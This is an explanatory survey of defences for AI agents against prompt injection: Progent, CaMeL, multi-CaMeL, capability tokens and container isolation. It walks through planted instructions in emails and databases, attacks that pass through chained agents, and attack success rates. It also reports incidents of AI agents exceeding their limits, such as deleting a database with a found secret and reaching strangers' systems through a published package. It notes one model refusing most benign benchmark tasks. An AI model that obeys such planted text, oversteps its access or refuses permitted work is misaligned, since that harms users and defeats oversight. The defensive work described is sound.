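In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". At first, Progent's rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, an office messaging service. A language model proposes new rules that let the agent read emails and post to Slack, and later limits the posts to the user's own account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries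 to do this, Progent blocks the call and returns an error, because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then goes on to post the summary.

The model that writes the rules also reads untrusted material, so an attacker could try to get it to loosen them. Progent therefore uses ordinary software to compare each proposed policy with the current one logically, so the wording of an email can't affect the result. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the current policy blocks. Any other change needs approval.

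Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

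In these tests, Progent approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the rule about A(P′) prevented nothing. The low rates reflect how well the model wrote the policies. The first policy alone, written from the user's request before the agent had read anything else, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Shi and colleagues also planted text telling the policy-writing model to allow every tool, which raised the rate only slightly.

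Progent's evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different hotel from the one it should have chosen. Progent cannot prevent these attacks, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel. The attacker influences the booking even though the agent's calls all follow its rules, so the agent has excess authority without excess permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about harmful text that the agent shows to a person.

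Later designs restrict the arguments further. In *ToolFence* (2026), a right to use a `send_money` tool covers only the exact recipient and amount in the user's request and can be used only once. *AgentCap* (2026) also checks where a protected argument came from, so it can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient that an attacker wrote into a document. It does not issue a right that would form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in the same session, so it can prevent an agent from having permission both to read private files and to send messages.

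Whether rules about a tool's arguments limit an agent's authority depends on the tool. An agent permitted to send £50 to the user's landlord once can do no more than that with the permission, whatever text it has read, because the amount and recipient determine almost all of the payment's effect. When the argument is a program, a rule can specify it completely and still give little basis for predicting what will happen when it runs.

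Suppose the team's rules forbid the agent to change `build.sh`, the script that starts the build. The build also runs test files and configuration files, and it installs the libraries listed in another file. The agent could put the same commands in any of these and still affect 45 objects. The ban helps only if it covers every file the build runs, but a coding agent's job is largely to write code that the tests will run. If the rules allowed changes only to a user manual, which no program executes, the agent could affect only the tracker and the repository, but it couldn't fix any bugs.

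### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Progent lets the agent read an attacker's instruction and then checks what the agent does about it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the instruction away from the model that decides what to do. It divides the work between two language models, following a pattern that Willison had proposed. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, CaMeL handles the request like this:

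1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes as a variable. The planning model never reads them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from. A policy can forbid the call if, for example, the summary contains private data that the recipient may not read.

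A planted instruction in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program that sends another email. It can still influence a choice already in the program. If the program sends an alert whenever the notes mention a fire, an attacker can trigger the alert by mentioning one.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested several newer models and also found low, though seldom zero, attack rates under defences of this kind.

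Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system of three agents, all using GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that queried the database and the agent that coordinated the work were unaffected because their planning models did not read the data. The coordinating agent then put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

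Each agent had kept untrusted text out of its own plan, as CaMeL requires, but the text became a trusted request when one agent passed it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator, keeping the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 attempts for each model and arrangement.

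| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models resisted nearly all attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because other researchers who adapted their attacks to each model succeeded against every frontier model they tried. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

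On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's results before anyone has seen them, so developers must describe the exact form of the results in advance.

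None of these tests used a policy on who may receive data, so they measure only the benefits and drawbacks of protecting the plan, not what step 4 would add to either.

CaMeL limits the authority of whoever wrote the untrusted text, but does much less to limit the authority of the agent itself. If the planning model misinterprets the user's request and writes a program that deletes the wrong records, the interpreter will run the program unless a policy forbids the deletion.

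In the build-server example, a user might ask the agent to fix a bug described in a report that an attacker wrote. The planning model writes a program with three steps: read the report, get a patch from the quarantined model, and push the patch to the branch. Nothing in the report can add a fourth step. But the quarantined model reads the report to write the patch, so the attacker may be able to influence the code, which the build server will run. A policy could block the agent from pushing code that depends on an outsider's report, but then the agent could not fix bugs that outsiders report. The agent can affect 45 objects whether or not there is an attacker.

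### Tools that act on one object

Progent's rules restrict a general tool after the model has filled in the tool's arguments. Developers can instead replace the general tool with one that works on a single object, much as Unix gives `cat` two open files but gives `cp` two file names.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does this for agents that work by writing code. For one request, the agent's environment contains a database of documents and one output file, `~/analysis/summary`. The agent can also send text to a second model, but the programming language's type system, which checks how code may use each value, prevents it from passing along the database or the file. The second model can return a misleading answer but cannot use the database or the file directly. The paper says that dividing work between two models in this way has been shown to prevent prompt injection. That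 claim is too strong for systems of several agents, given what Peters-Gill and colleagues found with three.

*L3M* (2026) restricts the tools an agent uses. A tool's code can reach files or the network only through functions that require a token, and only one part of the system can create tokens of a given type. A model cannot create one by writing text. The token for files lists the folders the agent may write to. An attempt to write to a user's login keys fails because the type for file paths cannot represent a location outside those folders. No file tool can write to the folder where L3M keeps its own records, so an agent cannot add to its own rights.

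If an agent has no token for the network, L3M doesn't offer the model any network tools, so the model never gets a refusal that it might dispute or work around. This might have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a secret string in a file and used it to delete the database. Under L3M the agent could still have read the string, but it couldn't have sent it anywhere without a network token.

The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't support this approach directly. An MCP server may give the host a "handle", such as a number for a shopping basket, to use in later calls. MCP's *Security Best Practices* says that a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should check that the handle belongs to the caller. This is sensible when an attacker might guess or steal the number, but it means that the handle only identifies the basket and the right to use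 it comes from elsewhere, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

The case for these designs depends on how their code works, so nobody has to estimate how often a model will resist an attack. An analyst can put the type checker or the token system in the reliance set and leave the model out. The drawback is that somebody has to prepare the right references for each request. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reduces this work by keeping most of the tools the same and rewriting only the small environment. These designs still don't suit some jobs. A user who says "refund the customer who complained this morning" expects the agent to find out who that was, and nobody can give the agent a reference to that one customer's account before knowing who the customer is.

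A reference limits permission exactly, but it limits authority only to the extent that nobody else acts on the object. If the team lets its agent write only to `manual.txt`, which no program runs, the agent can affect two objects, the tracker and the repository. If the team chooses `parser.py` instead, the tests will run whatever the agent writes there, and the number of objects it can affect goes back to 45, even though it still has permission to write to only one file.

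### Isolating the programs that use the agent's output

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, with the same rights as the program that starts them. *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a start-up command that installs a package and then sends the user's private login key to an attacker. It recommends running such servers in a container or another restricted environment, with minimal access to files and the network until the user grants more. This protects the computer from the server, but limiting what an agent can cause also means isolating the programs it affects indirectly, including ones that people don't usually think of as part of the agent.

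The build server is one of these. Running its scripts in a container without keys or a network connection reduces the total to 3, whatever the agent writes. Nobody has to list the files the build runs or work out whether a bug report was genuine.

The container also interferes with legitimate work. Tests that need the database will fail, so the team has to supply a copy with invented data. Someone also has to publish the finished package. Suppose a separate program takes it out of the container and publishes it. Apart from any effect on that program itself, the agent's authority then depends on what the program does with the package.

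| What happens to the finished package | Objects the agent can affect |
|---|---|
| It stays in the container | 3 |
| The program sends it to the registry, and one trial machine installs it | 5 |
| The program sends it to the registry, and all forty machines install it | 44 |

Trying a package on one machine first limits the damage only until someone approves it for the other 39. Malicious code that does nothing for a month would probably pass the trial unless a developer noticed it while reading the changes.

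Isolation limits both permission and authority, because code in the container cannot use the keys or send anything to a program that has them. It depends on whether the container is free of flaws and whether the team set it up correctly. An administrator can check for a mistake like the open connection in Anthropic's tests by trying to connect from inside the container, which is far easier than checking how a model will respond to every text it might read.

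### Usefulness and approvals

People use agents partly because they can handle a task whose steps nobody knows at the start. A strict design can rule out such tasks. Alice's list of jobs is an example, because the user's request doesn't say which tools the jobs will need. CaMeL's planning model cannot read her email, so it could not turn her list into a plan. Progent can handle the request, but only because a person or an automatic setting approves new rules after the agent has read the email.

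Benchmarks are an uncertain measure of how much usefulness is lost. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks in the multi-agent version, although these runs contained no attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became cautious. If so, its completion rates there are a poor guide to how it would perform in an office. They also found that stronger models lose less usefulness under CaMeL, which is encouraging, but the finding is based on five models and the pattern has exceptions.

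Approvals keep an agent flexible if people consider them properly, but the 93% approval rate for one coding agent's prompts suggests that they often don't. Shi and colleagues answer that only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, since the rest made the policy tighter. This should reduce fatigue, but any change an attacker wants will be among that 6%, in the same kind of prompt as the legitimate ones. The perfect score with human review depended on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unlimited recipients and would reject a malicious address.

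Designers can also reduce the number of prompts by granting more at a time. *Security Best Practices* recommends that servers request related scopes together so that users are asked less often, though it warns that users turn down requests that list too many scopes. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, has a mode that allows controlled edits to a project's files, asks the user about broad shell or network actions, and refuses destructive commands. The prompts then cover the actions that look most dangerous, but in the build-server example the dangerous action is an ordinary edit to a test file, which this mode might allow without asking.

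### Policies written by a model

If a model writes the rules, the agent is permitted to do whatever the model allows by mistake. ToolFence reduces this risk by using a separate model that reads only the user's request and trusted tool definitions, so an attacker's document cannot influence it. That doesn't help if the request is ambiguous. If a user writes "pay the usual people", for example, the model must guess who they are. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that unclear requests can produce policies that allow too much.

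Progent lets an organisation add fixed, hand-written rules. It applies these first, and no rule written for a particular task can permit a call they forbid. For example, a company could forbid all payments above £500 and let the model decide which other payments a task needs. Each mistaken payment could then lose up to £500, so the company would also need to limit the number of payments.

Hand-written rules can contain errors too, and the people who write them may know the tools only by their descriptions. A fixed rule that allows pushes to the unreviewed branch would look harmless to someone who didn't know about the build server. Before writing the rule, that person would need to find out which programs act on the branch and what keys those programs hold.

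### Services the operator doesn't control

An agent's operator can change its own build server but usually not another company's. Authorisation is optional under the MCP rules, and servers that run on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from their environment. A server that follows every rule may still do more with a request than its description covers. A token specifies its intended server and scopes, but it cannot control how the server's program behaves.

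If nobody on the team can check a service's code, it is safest to assume that the service may do anything its own permissions allow. The team can still control what reaches the service. It could remove the registry key from the build server, block all outgoing connections except to a few addresses, or put a small program in front of the registry that accepts one release a day after a developer has approved it. These controls work without the registry's cooperation, but they have to cover every route out. Claude Mythos 5 reached 15 strangers' systems by publishing a package on a public registry. Anthropic could have prevented this by cutting the connection, but it had no control over what those systems installed.

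The owners of the receiving systems can also protect themselves. If the forty machines belonged to customers, each customer could wait a week before installing a new version, or install it first on a machine with no access to anything important. Either precaution would reduce what the agent could cause, and would work just as well against a malicious package from a person.
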